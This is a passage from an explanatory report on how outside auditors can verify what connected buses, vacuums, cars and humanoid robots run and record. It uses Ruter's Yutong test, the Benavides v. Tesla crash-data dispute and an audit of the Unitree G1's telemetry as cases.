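An auditor who examines too few devices may miss the ones that run different software. The Chinese company Yutong made about 600 of the roughly 30,000 buses operating in England, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026). Suppose 30 of those 600 ran different software from the rest. An auditor who picked one bus at random would have a 95% chance of missing the difference. Examining 60 would reduce that chance to about 4%. But if only one bus were different, an auditor who examined 60 would still miss it 90% of the time.

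### Updates, builds and servers

An over-the-air update can make a finding out of date. The auditor can keep a device offline to prevent updates, but the device soon stops being typical of those other people own. A maker that can update devices individually could also, in principle, give a laboratory's robot different firmware from everyone else's. There seems to be no published case of a robot maker doing this, though Volkswagen's software for detecting emissions tests served much the same purpose.

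Makers also sell different builds at the same time, often for ordinary reasons such as local rules. Yutong's new buses in Norway accept over-the-air updates. Its new buses in Britain do not, according to routeone's *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports* (2025). The British dealer, Pelican, updates them in person after the operator gives written permission. Singapore's transport authority said its 20 Yutong buses had no over-the-air capability either, according to RSIS's *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026). Auditors in Oslo and Singapore could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether Yutong buses accept over-the-air updates.

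The British difference may lie in the dealer's procedure rather than in the bus. Pelican did not require all updates to be done in person at a workshop until 2025, and it also told operators unhappy with over-the-air functions that they could unplug the SIM card. RSIS reports that a British inquiry concluded in January 2026 that disabling the buses remotely was technically possible. The workshop rule covers only what the dealer does, so someone would still have to examine a bus to find out what it would accept.

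Even identical programs can behave differently because of their settings, as with the engine controllers whose settings disabled Volkswagen's test detector.

A device's behaviour can also change without any change to the device. SharkNinja's cloud fix for its vacuums, which Modern Robotics & A.I. dates to 20 July 2026, stopped strangers from accessing stored home maps, Wi-Fi passwords and, on some models, cameras. Unitree also corrected a flaw affecting its G1 humanoid partly on its servers that month. These changes made owners safer, but a company can just as easily loosen permissions on its servers, and an auditor who reads only the firmware will not notice either kind of change.

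### The buses inside the mountain

In the summer of 2025, Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and neighbouring Akershus, tested two electric buses in a disused mine west of Oslo, where the rock shielded them from outside signals. One was a new Yutong and the other a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. Bus-News reports that the test was called "Lion Cage" and that two outside experts supported it, Tor Indstøy of the telecoms company Telenor and Arild Tjomsland of the University of South-Eastern Norway.

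The testers wanted to know whether the cameras could send footage out of the bus and whether anyone could interfere with the bus through its internet connection. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* gives the main results. An Associated Press report in Fortune, *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025), adds the finding that nobody can drive the buses remotely.

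| Finding | Kind of claim | What could make it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Yutong has direct digital access to each of its buses for updates and diagnostics | Capability | A firewall, or a change to the update system |
| Yutong can reach the battery and power controls over the mobile network, so it could in theory stop the bus | Capability, partly inferred | A firewall, or a redesign of the bus |
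| The cameras are not connected to the internet, so they can't send pictures | Absence | New wiring, or perhaps new software |
| The VDL can't receive over-the-air updates | Absence | New equipment |
| Nobody can drive the buses remotely | Absence | New equipment, or perhaps new software |

None of these claims is about conduct. The testers found a route to the power controls and inferred that the maker, Yutong, could use it to stop a bus. Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever done so, or that the testers had stopped a bus themselves through the mobile link. The inference seems reasonable, since a bus without power doesn't move, but a demonstration would have been stronger evidence.

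The finding about the cameras is the most reassuring, but an update might change it if a cable or radio link already connects the cameras to the modem and the software simply doesn't use it. The same test showed that Yutong can send updates. An update can't add a missing link, but Ruter's summary doesn't include whether one exists. It also gives Ruter's conclusions without the measurements behind them, so other people can't easily check them.

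The experts also found vulnerabilities in a Chinese software-update platform whose customers include Yutong. The platform's provider has since fixed them. Ruter doesn't describe what an attacker could have done, but the vulnerabilities may have allowed people other than the maker to interfere with the buses.

The two buses differed in age as well as origin, so the test can't show that Chinese buses are riskier than European ones. According to a commentary on transport.no (2025), a new European bus would have contained many of the same components as the Chinese one. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* points out that the new Mercedes eIntouro also has over-the-air updates. The test supports a claim about one new Yutong, and perhaps about others with the same build.

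### Yutong's denial

Yutong called remote control of its buses "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus, the company said that the telematics unit, which handles outside communication, has no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or braking. It also said that over-the-air updates require the operator's explicit approval and affect only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions.

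Ruter agreed that nobody could drive the bus remotely, so part of this denial answers an accusation it didn't make. Ruter was concerned about the battery and power supply, which Yutong's list of unconnected systems doesn't mention by name. A maker with no access to the brakes might still be able to disable a bus through its power supply.

But the two accounts conflict on what the connection can reach. If updates affect only comfort, interface and diagnostics, they shouldn't be able to reach the power controls. An independent expert with the bus's wiring diagrams and the telematics unit's firmware could probably settle this. The approval rule doesn't settle it, because the rule may be only Yutong's promise not to send unapproved updates rather than a check that the bus itself enforces.

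### What Ruter and the authorities did

Ruter responded with stricter security requirements for new buses and began developing firewalls to keep control local. It is also introducing a way to delay signals to the bus so that Ruter can examine updates before they arrive. It considers this feasible because the Yutong's systems are only loosely connected, with a single route from outside to the critical functions. It expects the next generation of buses to be harder to isolate.

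Delaying an update doesn't necessarily let Ruter read it. In *ITS Norway mener*, Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) describe the update process for modern vehicles as encrypted, controlled by the maker and covered by its intellectual property rights. Ruter could use the delay to refuse the update or to ask Yutong what it does, but may have to take Yutong's answer on trust.

People have also overstated how easily an operator can cut the connection. Bus-News reported that removing the SIM card immediately disconnects the bus, and Pelican said that unplugging it has no effect on how the bus drives. Tjomsland, who took part in the test, and Breivik write that the testers never demonstrated this and had only suggested isolating the communication module that contains the SIM card, as a possible protection against incoming data. Tjomsland and Breivik also warn that signals can reach a vehicle through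 Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite, and that a maker can build in an electronic SIM that is hard to find. They expected further tests in autumn 2026.

In *Supplerende tildelingsbrev nr. 10 oppdrag nr.18* (2026), sent in May, Norway's transport ministry, Samferdselsdepartementet, ordered the national road authority to study what data passes to and from buses. The authority must also assess whether buses can run for long periods without a network connection, and carry out physical tests if they seem useful. Its report is due by 1 February 2027.

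In August, before the results were in, Samferdselsdepartementet's *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026) proposed advising public buyers to get a substantial share of their buses from countries with which Norway has security cooperation, and to avoid depending on a few makers. It would also exempt city buses from the zero-emission rule where security requires it. The road authority estimates that, without such measures, about 60% of Norway's buses will come from countries outside that cooperation by 2033. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frp krever Kina-stopp for nye busser i Oslo* reports that 305 of Ruter's 1,401 buses, or about 22%, are currently Chinese-made.

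Samferdselsdepartementet considers it unlikely that Chinese actors would attack their own vehicle brands, and stresses that modern buses in general have these weaknesses. It wants to spread the risk whatever the technical study finds, partly because vulnerabilities in vehicle software are hard to detect and makers can change the software over the air. Buyers who can't verify what a bus will do can still avoid having a whole fleet that one company could stop. The consultation closed on 19 November 2026.

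Denmark's largest public transport company, Movia, commissioned an assessment from the consultancy EY and released it on 16 September 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*, EY found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk, and gave Yutong 100% for "documented alignment" on software updates. But EY relied on questionnaires and documents and did not test a bus. The score is therefore evidence about Yutong's paperwork, and it can't resolve the disagreement with Ruter about what the mobile link reaches.

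Movia still planned to ask for clearer contract terms on remote access, updates and the reporting of security incidents. Eleven days after the EY release, Hemmer-Hansen (2026), in *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine*, reported that the company would tighten security in response to the Norwegian test. In 2025, Movia had estimated that choosing European-made electric buses in future tenders would cost an extra 13 to 26 million Danish kroner a year.

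### Linking source code to a device

Reproducible builds, which link source code to a firmware image, are one technique that could give buyers better evidence than a questionnaire. If a programmer compiles the same source code on two computers, the files often differ slightly because they contain details such as the date or folder names. If the maker removes these differences, anyone with the source code and the same tools can produce an identical file. An auditor can then compare the hash of their own build with the hash of the maker's firmware image. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash.

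An auditor needs the source code to check a reproducible build, and still has to read that code to find out what it does. The auditor also has to trust the compiler, since a corrupted one could insert the same hidden function into everyone's copy. Reproducible builds are less useful for a learned policy, because training is expensive to repeat and often produces slightly different weights each time. An auditor can confirm that two robots hold the same model file, but usually can't rebuild the file to check how the maker trained it.

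Measured boot deals with the next link, between an image and a device. As a device starts, each program calculates the hash of the next one before running it, and a security chip adds the result to a register, R:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(next program))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two numbers end to end. Suppose a robot loads a start-up program, then an operating system, then a control program. The chip updates the register once for each, so the final value depends on all three programs and their order. Software can update the register this way but can't set it to a chosen value. An attacker who modifies the control program therefore can't use it to conceal the change by restoring the value that the original would have produced.

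Measured boot only records which software loads. Many devices also use secure boot, which blocks software that lacks the maker's signature. This helps protect an owner from criminals, but not from an undisclosed function in software the maker signed.

Both methods depend on the security chip and on the first program in the chain, which no earlier program has measured. The chip and that program can both have flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that in December 2026 Anthropic described a flaw its Claude models had found in Caliptra, an open-source security chip design. Caliptra's developers have since patched the flaw.

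### Asking a device what it has loaded

Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check this record. RFC 9334, the Internet Engineering Task Force's 2023 description of how such systems work, calls the device the attester. The attester sends signed evidence, such as its register value, to a verifier, which compares it with reference values for known software. The verifier then passes its judgement to a relying party, such as a bus operator deciding whether to put a vehicle into service. An endorser, often the chip's manufacturer, vouches for the signing key. The verifier can stop a device from reusing an old report by first sending it a random number that the signed reply must include.

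In an outside audit, what a match shows depends on who supplies the reference value. If the robot's maker supplies it, a match shows only that the robot loaded software the maker recognises. If an auditor calculates it from firmware they have examined, a match shows that the robot loaded that firmware. An auditor could then query all 600 of England's Yutong buses instead of taking 60 apart, and could find a single bus with different software. This would work only if every bus had a suitable chip and responded to queries from outsiders, and the auditor would still have to trust the chip and whoever vouches for it.

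An attestation describes what a device loaded, so it can't rule out that a program changed after starting or that an update will arrive an hour later. It also covers only the parts the device measures. A robot may have separate processors for its modem, cameras and motors, each with its own firmware, and may download settings after it starts. The Shark vacuums could have given the same attestation before and after 20 July. To detect that change, an auditor would also have needed evidence about the permissions on SharkNinja's servers.

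### Proving which code moved a motor

A robot can load one program while another controls its motors. Researchers have therefore developed "proofs of execution". In a typical design, extra hardware monitors the processor and sets a flag only if specified code runs from start to finish without interference. The device then signs a report containing the code's hash, its output and the flag. If the output is a motor command, the report links that command to that code. Prototypes run on microcontrollers, the small processors in sensors and appliances, which are far simpler than the computer a vision-language-action model needs.

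The auditor has to trust the monitoring hardware and check that the processor's output reaches the motor and that no second controller can override it. Even then, the proof may not identify who made the decision. Suppose NEO's motor program carries out joint targets from the robot's own policy in the morning and from an employee in a headset in the afternoon. The same code would run both times, and both proofs would be valid. To distinguish the two cases, the proof would also have to cover where the targets came from.

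No robot on sale appears to offer outsiders any of these proofs in a form they could check against their own reference values. Some makers may use attestation, for example to keep modified robots off their servers, but then the maker does the checking and the owner learns nothing. Cost is probably not the main obstacle, because the chips needed for measured boot have been common in office computers for years. An auditor can work without the maker's help only if the maker has already built the measurements into the robot and let outsiders request them.

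## What actuator logs record and how far they can be trusted

Without proof of which code moved a motor, an auditor usually has to rely on the robot's logs to learn what it did, and the maker's own software writes those logs.

### What an entry contains

Besides commands and measurements, a good log includes the software version, the mode and any intervention by a person. An entry for one joint of an imaginary humanoid might look like this:

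| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time | 10:14:03.250 |
| Software version | 4.2.1 |
| Mode | Autonomous |
| Joint | Right elbow |
| Commanded position | 45.0° |
| Measured position | 41.8° |
| Motor current | 3.1 A |
| Operator intervention | None |

The mode field could show whether a robot such as NEO was folding a shirt on its own or under an employee's control, but only if the maker logs the mode and the auditor has reason to trust the entry.

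Robots produce far more of this data than they can easily keep. A four-legged robot has to correct its balance 100 to 1,000 times a second, according to Sabouri. A robot with 30 joints that saved four 4-byte numbers for each joint 1,000 times a second would produce 480 kilobytes a second, or about 41 gigabytes a day. That would fill 64 gigabytes of storage in about a day and a half. If the robot saved the same numbers once a second, the storage would last more than four years, but a collision lasting a tenth of a second might not appear in the log.

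One compromise is to keep a sparse log all the time and save detailed data only around an incident. Makers seldom publish how long they keep either kind, so an auditor should copy the logs soon after the incident.

### Command, movement and cause

The first thing to check is whether the robot moved as commanded. In the example, the controller requested 45.0° and the elbow reached 41.8°. The arm may still have been moving, or something may have blocked it. The current helps to distinguish these, because a motor's torque is roughly proportional to it:

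τ = k · N · I

Here τ is the torque at the joint, k is the motor's torque constant, N is the gear ratio and I is the current. If k is 0.1 newton-metres per ampere and N is 100, a current of 3.1 amperes gives about 31 newton-metres before friction losses. If the elbow normally needs 12 newton-metres to hold the forearm at that angle, the arm was probably pushing against something, but we can't tell from these numbers whether it was a table or a person.

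A measured position can also be misleading. A sensor on the motor shaft will register a turn even when a worn belt slips and the arm stays still. A vacuum's wheel can likewise spin on a wet floor without moving the vacuum.

A log can also differ from what happened. The software may skip events, the clock may be wrong, or someone may have changed the entries. Comparing commands with measurements won't reveal this if both are false but agree with each other.

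Even a complete and accurate log may not explain why something happened. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on (Associated Press, 2026). *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, confirmed that he had engaged it. But data from the car indicated that he then overrode it by fully pressing the accelerator, and that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

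These data show that the car sped up because the driver pressed the pedal, but not why the driver pressed it. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published the report. The driver had engaged the self-driving software and was overriding it at the same time, so a simple yes or no can't adequately answer whether self-driving was on.

### False readings in a centrifuge plant and a robot controller

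The best-known case of false machine readings is Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reports that Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during the attack, so the plant seemed to its operators to be running normally. A log kept in the control room would presumably have contained the same false readings, however carefully the operators protected it.

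Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues (2017) demonstrated something similar on a robot. In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, they showed that an attacker could alter the status information an operator sees, hiding the robot's true condition. TrendAI's summary of the research lists injury to the operator as a possible effect. For example, someone might walk up to an arm that the screen wrongly shows as stopped.

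In both cases an attacker falsified the data, so neither is evidence that robot makers falsify logs. But both show that software between a sensor and a screen can misreport what a machine is doing, and a robot's maker already controls that software.

Makers can protect a log against later changes by chaining its entries with hashes, much as measured boot does with programs. If the owner keeps a copy of the latest hash, they can detect any change to earlier entries. But the chain also preserves false readings, and it can't recover events that the software never logged.

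### The missing crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

A log is also useless to an auditor who can't get it. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. When he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla.

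The plaintiffs asked for the "snapshot", a package of data that the Autopilot computer compiles after a crash and sends to Tesla. Tesla can turn a snapshot into an augmented video of what the car's systems were detecting, processing and commanding. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes the dispute. After the plaintiffs began requesting crash data in May 2023, Tesla found video from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic logs. It searched its servers for a snapshot under the identifiers it normally uses, found none, and concluded that the car had never sent one.

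In August 2024, the plaintiffs got the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the entire snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla then admitted that the data had been on its servers all along.

*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post article by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes how a Tesla uploaded a data snapshot immediately after the crash, received an automatic confirmation, and then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. An outside specialist known online as greentheonly found the marked data within minutes in a forensic copy of the Autopilot computer's contents.

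He had strongly opposed Tesla's proposal to switch on the original computer to see what it held. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, explained that switching it on starts automatic processes, which can include software updates, that could have damaged the snapshot. For the same reason, an auditor examining a robot after an accident would be wise to copy its memory before switching it on.

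The augmented video showed the car detecting a vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet. At a steady 62 miles an hour, those distances correspond to about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs also argued that other log data showed the radar detecting the parked car from more than 350 feet, or almost four seconds, away.

Both sides used the video at trial. Tesla's lawyer argued that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending. The snapshot was good evidence of what the car had detected, but the jury still had to decide who was to blame.

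The plaintiffs also accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the data. An Autopilot software engineer and manager testified that someone at Tesla had probably acted to delete the copy on the company's central database. But in April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld the data or tried to destroy it. She called Tesla's failure to find the data negligent and ordered the company to reimburse the plaintiffs' related costs. If she was right, a company can sincerely report that it has no data and be wrong, even during a lawsuit over someone's death.

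In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

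Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, filed a brief supporting Tesla in July 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed its own brief that month, listed the case as pending, and there seems to have been no ruling since.

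Such data may be harder to recover now. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla was tightening access to crash data and that he could no longer extract it from a car that crashed in the same way.

### A command in a vacuum's log

An engineer named Harishankar found evidence in his iLife A11 robot vacuum's log of an action against the vacuum itself. He had noticed that it was constantly sending logs and telemetry to its maker, and had blocked the telemetry servers on his home network but left the update servers reachable. Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to disable smart vacuum* reports that the vacuum then worked for a while before it would no longer start. It ran normally at the service centre but failed again a few days after each return.

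Harishankar eventually took the vacuum apart and got into its software through a debugging service with no password. In the log, he found a command whose timestamp matched the moment the vacuum stopped working. He reversed the command and restarted the vacuum, and it worked again.

Undoing the command fixed the vacuum, which is fairly strong evidence that the command had disabled it. This is weaker evidence about who sent the command. Tom's Hardware attributes it to the maker, iLife, but includes no reply from the company. Harishankar wrote that "someone—or something" had issued it, and left open whether it was a punishment or an automatic response. A program on the vacuum might have generated the command after losing contact with the telemetry servers. A network recording showing a message arriving just before the vacuum stopped would have made a remote command more likely.

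An auditor with full access to a device can also change its log. There is no sign that Harishankar did, but a maker could raise the possibility in a dispute. To guard against this, an auditor can copy the device's memory before changing anything and give a hash of the copy to someone both sides trust.

### Checking a log against physical measurements

The best check on a log is a measurement made without the robot's software, and the most obvious source is an external camera. In Katy, security camera footage showed the car continuing straight through an intersection where it had to turn right, leaving the road and hitting the house. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 31 metres a second, or roughly a metre per frame at 30 frames a second. Anyone who can measure distances in such footage can therefore estimate a car's speed without data from the maker, but can't tell whether the driver's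 foot was on the accelerator.

When two reports rely on the same log, their agreement doesn't show that the log is accurate. Three days after the Katy crash, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that the driver had pressed the accelerator to 100% and that the car had reached 73 miles an hour (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The NTSB published very similar findings three weeks later. Both accounts presumably come from the car's own recorded data, and Tesla is a party to the NTSB's investigation, so their agreement can't show that the car recorded the pedal correctly.

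Power use is another check on the log, because motors need energy whatever the log contains. Suppose a humanoid uses 40 watts standing still and 250 watts walking, and its log shows that it stood still for four hours after a full charge. It should have used 160 watt-hours, so if the charger has to replace 580, the log is probably wrong or incomplete. Two hours of walking would account for the extra 420 watt-hours. An owner could measure the energy used to recharge the robot with a meter at the wall socket, after allowing for charging losses. The total wouldn't reveal where the robot went, and heavy computing could also account for some of the extra energy.

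Sound can reveal more about a robot's movements. Surve and colleagues note in their review of humanoid security that people can extract operational data by passively monitoring sound and electromagnetic emissions. In *Fingerprinting Robot Movements via Acoustic Side Channel* (2022), Shah, Ahmed and Nagaraja recorded a robot arm with a smartphone's microphone and trained a classifier on the sound. The classifier identified individual movements with about 75% accuracy and whole workflows with about 62%, though it recognised some complex jobs, such as packing, almost perfectly.

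When the recordings passed through an internet call, accuracy in identifying individual movements rose to about 90%. This odd improvement, like the effect of delay in the group's traffic study, might come from how the researchers collected the data. In another study, the group identified movements from radio-frequency emissions with at least 96% accuracy. These were laboratory tests with known movements, and a humanoid in a noisy kitchen would be much harder to follow.

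An auditor can still test a log without recognising every movement. If the log shows a robot on its charger from two to four o'clock, and a microphone picks up its motors at three, the log is missing something. One clear contradiction is enough to discredit that part of the log. Agreement is less informative, because a recording of an arm moving at the logged time can't confirm the logged mode, software version or reason for the movement.

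### What the law requires

European law is beginning to require more logging, but it often gives the data to authorities rather than owners. The main rules are the EU's Machinery Regulation, Data Act and AI Act, and UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that can keep their lane without the driver's constant attention.

| Rule | What it requires | Who can get the data | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
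| Machinery Regulation | Records of interventions and safety software versions, kept for five years | National authorities, on a reasoned request | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| Data Act | Access to data that the maker can readily obtain, but no new logging | The user, and others the user chooses | Has applied since 12 September 2025 |
| AI Act | Automatic event logs for high-risk systems, generally kept for at least six months | The provider and the organisation using the system; authorities on request | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
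| UN Regulation No. 157 | A record of when the system was on and when control changed hands | Depends on national and regional law | In force since January 2021 |

The Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring the kind of log an auditor would want. Machines must collect evidence of legitimate and illegitimate interventions in their software. If a machine's behaviour can evolve after sale, it must also record data about its safety-related decisions, and the maker must ensure that the data is kept for a year. But authorities can request the data only to check that the machine complies with the regulation. The regulation also excludes most household appliances, so it probably wouldn't have helped Harishankar with his vacuum. It is less clear whether a home humanoid counts as one.

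The Data Act is more useful to owners. Someone who owns or rents a connected product can request the data it generates, free of charge and at the same quality the maker has. They can also tell the maker to send the data to a third party, such as a university lab. Connected products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 must, where relevant and technically feasible, let the user access the data directly.

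But the Data Act does not require robots to save any data. If a motor controller measures its current 1,000 times a second and discards each value, the owner cannot request those values. The act generally excludes information that a company infers from the raw data, and in some circumstances the maker can refuse access to protect trade secrets or safety. The owner also has to rely on the maker to search for the data, and could get the answer the plaintiffs in Florida got, that the company looked and found nothing.

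The AI Act requires logging only for systems it classifies as high-risk, and a robot vacuum is unlikely to be one. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the requirement to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They also agreed to deal with AI in machinery mainly through the Machinery Regulation, so the AI Act's logging requirement may never apply directly to a factory robot.

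Regulation No. 157 requires a car to record the time of events such as the system being switched on or off, the system asking the driver to take over, and the driver overriding it. The record must also identify the software version and be protected against manipulation. These entries would help establish whether the driver or the system was in control, but unlike Tesla's snapshot, they don't include what the car detected. The regulation also doesn't cover Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), because that system requires the driver to remain responsible at all times. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving, which also includes data storage requirements.

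New cars in the EU must also have an event data recorder, which saves data such as speed and braking from the last few seconds before a crash. EU law allows national authorities to use this data for accident research and vehicle approval, but doesn't give the driver a general right to it.

From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require connected products, including robot vacuums, to record security-related activity such as changes to their data or functions. This might include a command that disables a vacuum. None of these laws requires a home robot to record how each joint moves.

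## The Unitree G1: one humanoid examined by several methods

The Chinese company Unitree sells the G1, a humanoid robot with a base price of about $13,500, according to HumanoidGuide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026). Security researchers have examined it more closely than any other humanoid, mainly because they can afford one. It is also common for a humanoid. Unitree shipped more than 5,000 of the roughly 15,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, while Tesla and Figure shipped a few hundred each at most, according to Fortune's *China's robot makers shipped 25x more units than U.S. rivals in 2025* (2026).

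The most detailed audit is *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, by Mayoral-Vilches (2025), who founded Alias Robotics. It examines the G1 through a physical teardown, firmware analysis, a recording of data inside the robot and a measurement of its network traffic, so the G1 is a good test of what these methods can prove together.

### From the chest plate to the telemetry

The teardown identified the G1's main processor, memory, storage and Wi-Fi module behind the chest plate. Mayoral-Vilches then gained access to the robot's software, using a method he chose not to publish, and copied its files. He found that one program starts all the others and restarts any that stop.

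Two layers of encryption protected that program's settings. He broke the outer layer easily because every G1 used the same key. The inner layer depends on details of the individual robot's hardware, and he failed to break it after more than 500 attempts. The "complete" settings file in the report's appendix therefore seems to be a reconstruction from the program's code and behaviour, not a decrypted original.

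He called the G1's security architecture probably the most elaborate yet seen in a commercial robot, and rated it B+ in one chapter and B in the conclusions. In his comparison with other robots, he credited the G1 with having no hardcoded secrets, although he had found a key that all G1s share.

The G1 encrypts its telemetry with TLS, so a recording at the owner's router would have shown only how much data went where. On 9 September 2025, Mayoral-Vilches instead recorded data inside the robot for ten minutes, at the point where its programs passed the data to the encryption software. This method lets an auditor read the messages without impersonating the server, but it requires deep access to the robot and captures only what the monitored programs send.

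### What left the robot and what stayed on it

The recorded messages were status reports of 4.5 to 4.6 kilobytes each. They contained:

- the battery's charge, current, temperatures and cell voltages
- the robot's tilt and heading
- the position and temperature of each joint motor
- a list of the robot's programs and whether they were running
- the load on its processor, memory and storage.

The G1 connected to Unitree's servers within five seconds of starting up and was set to send a report every 300 seconds. Mayoral-Vilches found no request for the owner's consent and no way to opt out.

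At that rate, the robot would send 288 reports a day. Joint positions taken five minutes apart are far too sparse to reconstruct its movements, but the reports would show when someone was using it. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, an article from CIIRC, a Czech technical university's robotics institute, points out that even data about motors and orientation can reveal people's routines if a company collects it for long enough.

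The more alarming data was on the robot but not in the published messages. A voice program continuously captured sound from the microphones and passed it to other programs. The camera produced video, the laser scanner made 3D maps, and other sensors tracked the robot's location. The firmware also contained an Amazon library for streaming video to the cloud.

| Finding | Evidence | What it supports |
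|---|---|---|
| The G1 sent battery, joint, motion and service status | Messages recorded before encryption | A conduct claim about ten minutes in September 2025 |
| The G1 captured sound continuously | A running program and an internal data channel | A conduct claim about the inside of the robot |
| The G1 could stream video to the cloud | A camera and a streaming library | A capability claim |
| The G1 sent sound, video or maps to Unitree | No published message | Nothing yet |

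The microphones and the streaming library also have ordinary uses, such as letting the robot answer spoken questions and letting the owner view the camera feed on a phone.

The internal channels carried sensor data unencrypted, so someone with access to the owner's local network could listen in. This is a privacy weakness, but it does not show that Unitree received the data.

The report's abstract goes further than its evidence by listing audio and visual data among the things the robot transmits. The conclusions list only battery, orientation, motor and service data. Mayoral-Vilches also wrote a shorter companion brief with Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who had independently found other flaws in Unitree's robots. In the brief, they introduce the surveillance channels by admitting that "our limited telemetry inspection didn't allow us to confirm this". They then argue that the channels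 could be used for surveillance, which is a capability claim.

Yet the brief titles this case study "Humanoids as Surveillance Trojan Horses", and the full report calls the evidence for an "espionage platform" unequivocal. The report also recommends defending robots with AI security tools, which Alias Robotics makes. This is a good reason to rely more on the recorded messages than on the abstract, since it doesn't make the messages less credible.

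The G1 restarts its telemetry programs when someone stops them, encrypts its settings and resists debugging. Mayoral-Vilches also infers from these features that Unitree wanted to keep owners from turning off surveillance. But a maker might restart programs automatically so that the robot doesn't fail in the middle of a task, and makers have ordinary reasons for encryption. The firmware doesn't show why Unitree added these features.

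### Two incompatible data rates

During the ten minutes, according to the full report, the G1 sent 187,378 bytes to its main server and 27,301 bytes to a second one. For the main server, that is an average of

187,378 × 8 / 600 ≈ 2,500 bits per second

or 2.5 kilobits a second. But the same paragraph gives the rate as about 1.03 megabits a second, which is 412 times as high. At that rate, the robot would have sent about 77 megabytes in ten minutes and 11 gigabytes a day. For the second server, the report gives 0.39 megabits a second, more than 1,000 times the rate that its byte count implies. Since the two ratios differ, a single mistake in the units can't explain both.

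The report calls these figures "delivery rates", so they may be Linux's estimates of how quickly each connection delivered recent data. Such an estimate can stay high even if the connection is silent most of the time. A robot could send a short message every few minutes and still have a delivery rate of 1.03 megabits a second. If the figures are these estimates, the byte counts are a better guide to how much data left the robot.

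The difference matters because ten minutes of live video would fit in 77 megabytes but not in 187 kilobytes. The companion brief gives only the higher rates, without the byte counts. The blog Robots in Life also reports a throughput of about 1 megabit a second, and wrongly says that the findings are peer-reviewed.

The byte count doesn't match the status reports either. At one report every 300 seconds, a ten-minute recording would contain two reports, or three if it began and ended with one. Three 4.6-kilobyte reports total 13.8 kilobytes, about 7% of what the robot sent to the main server. Encryption adds some bytes, but far too few to account for the other 93%.

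The total would fit about 41 reports. The robot may have sent one every 15 seconds, despite its settings. The count may instead have begun when the connection opened, in which case 41 reports at the normal interval would take about 3.4 hours. Or the robot may have sent something else that the report doesn't describe. Publishing the complete recording, with the robot's identifiers removed, would probably settle this.

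Whatever the explanation, the byte count limits what could have left over the main telemetry link during those ten minutes. If the whole 187,378 bytes had been available for one kind of data, they would have held roughly the following:

| Kind of data | Assumed size | Amount that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality video | 500 kilobits a second | 3 seconds |
| Telephone-quality sound | 64 kilobits a second | 23 seconds |
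| Compressed speech | 16 kilobits a second | 94 seconds |
| Text of continuous talk | 54 kilobytes an hour | 3.5 hours |

The G1 therefore did not stream continuous video or ordinary-quality sound to the main server during the recording. It could have sent a photograph, a short clip or a transcript of everything anyone said. It could also have streamed continuous sound of very poor quality, since some military radios compress intelligible speech to 2.4 kilobits a second or less, but there is no sign that the G1 compresses speech this way.

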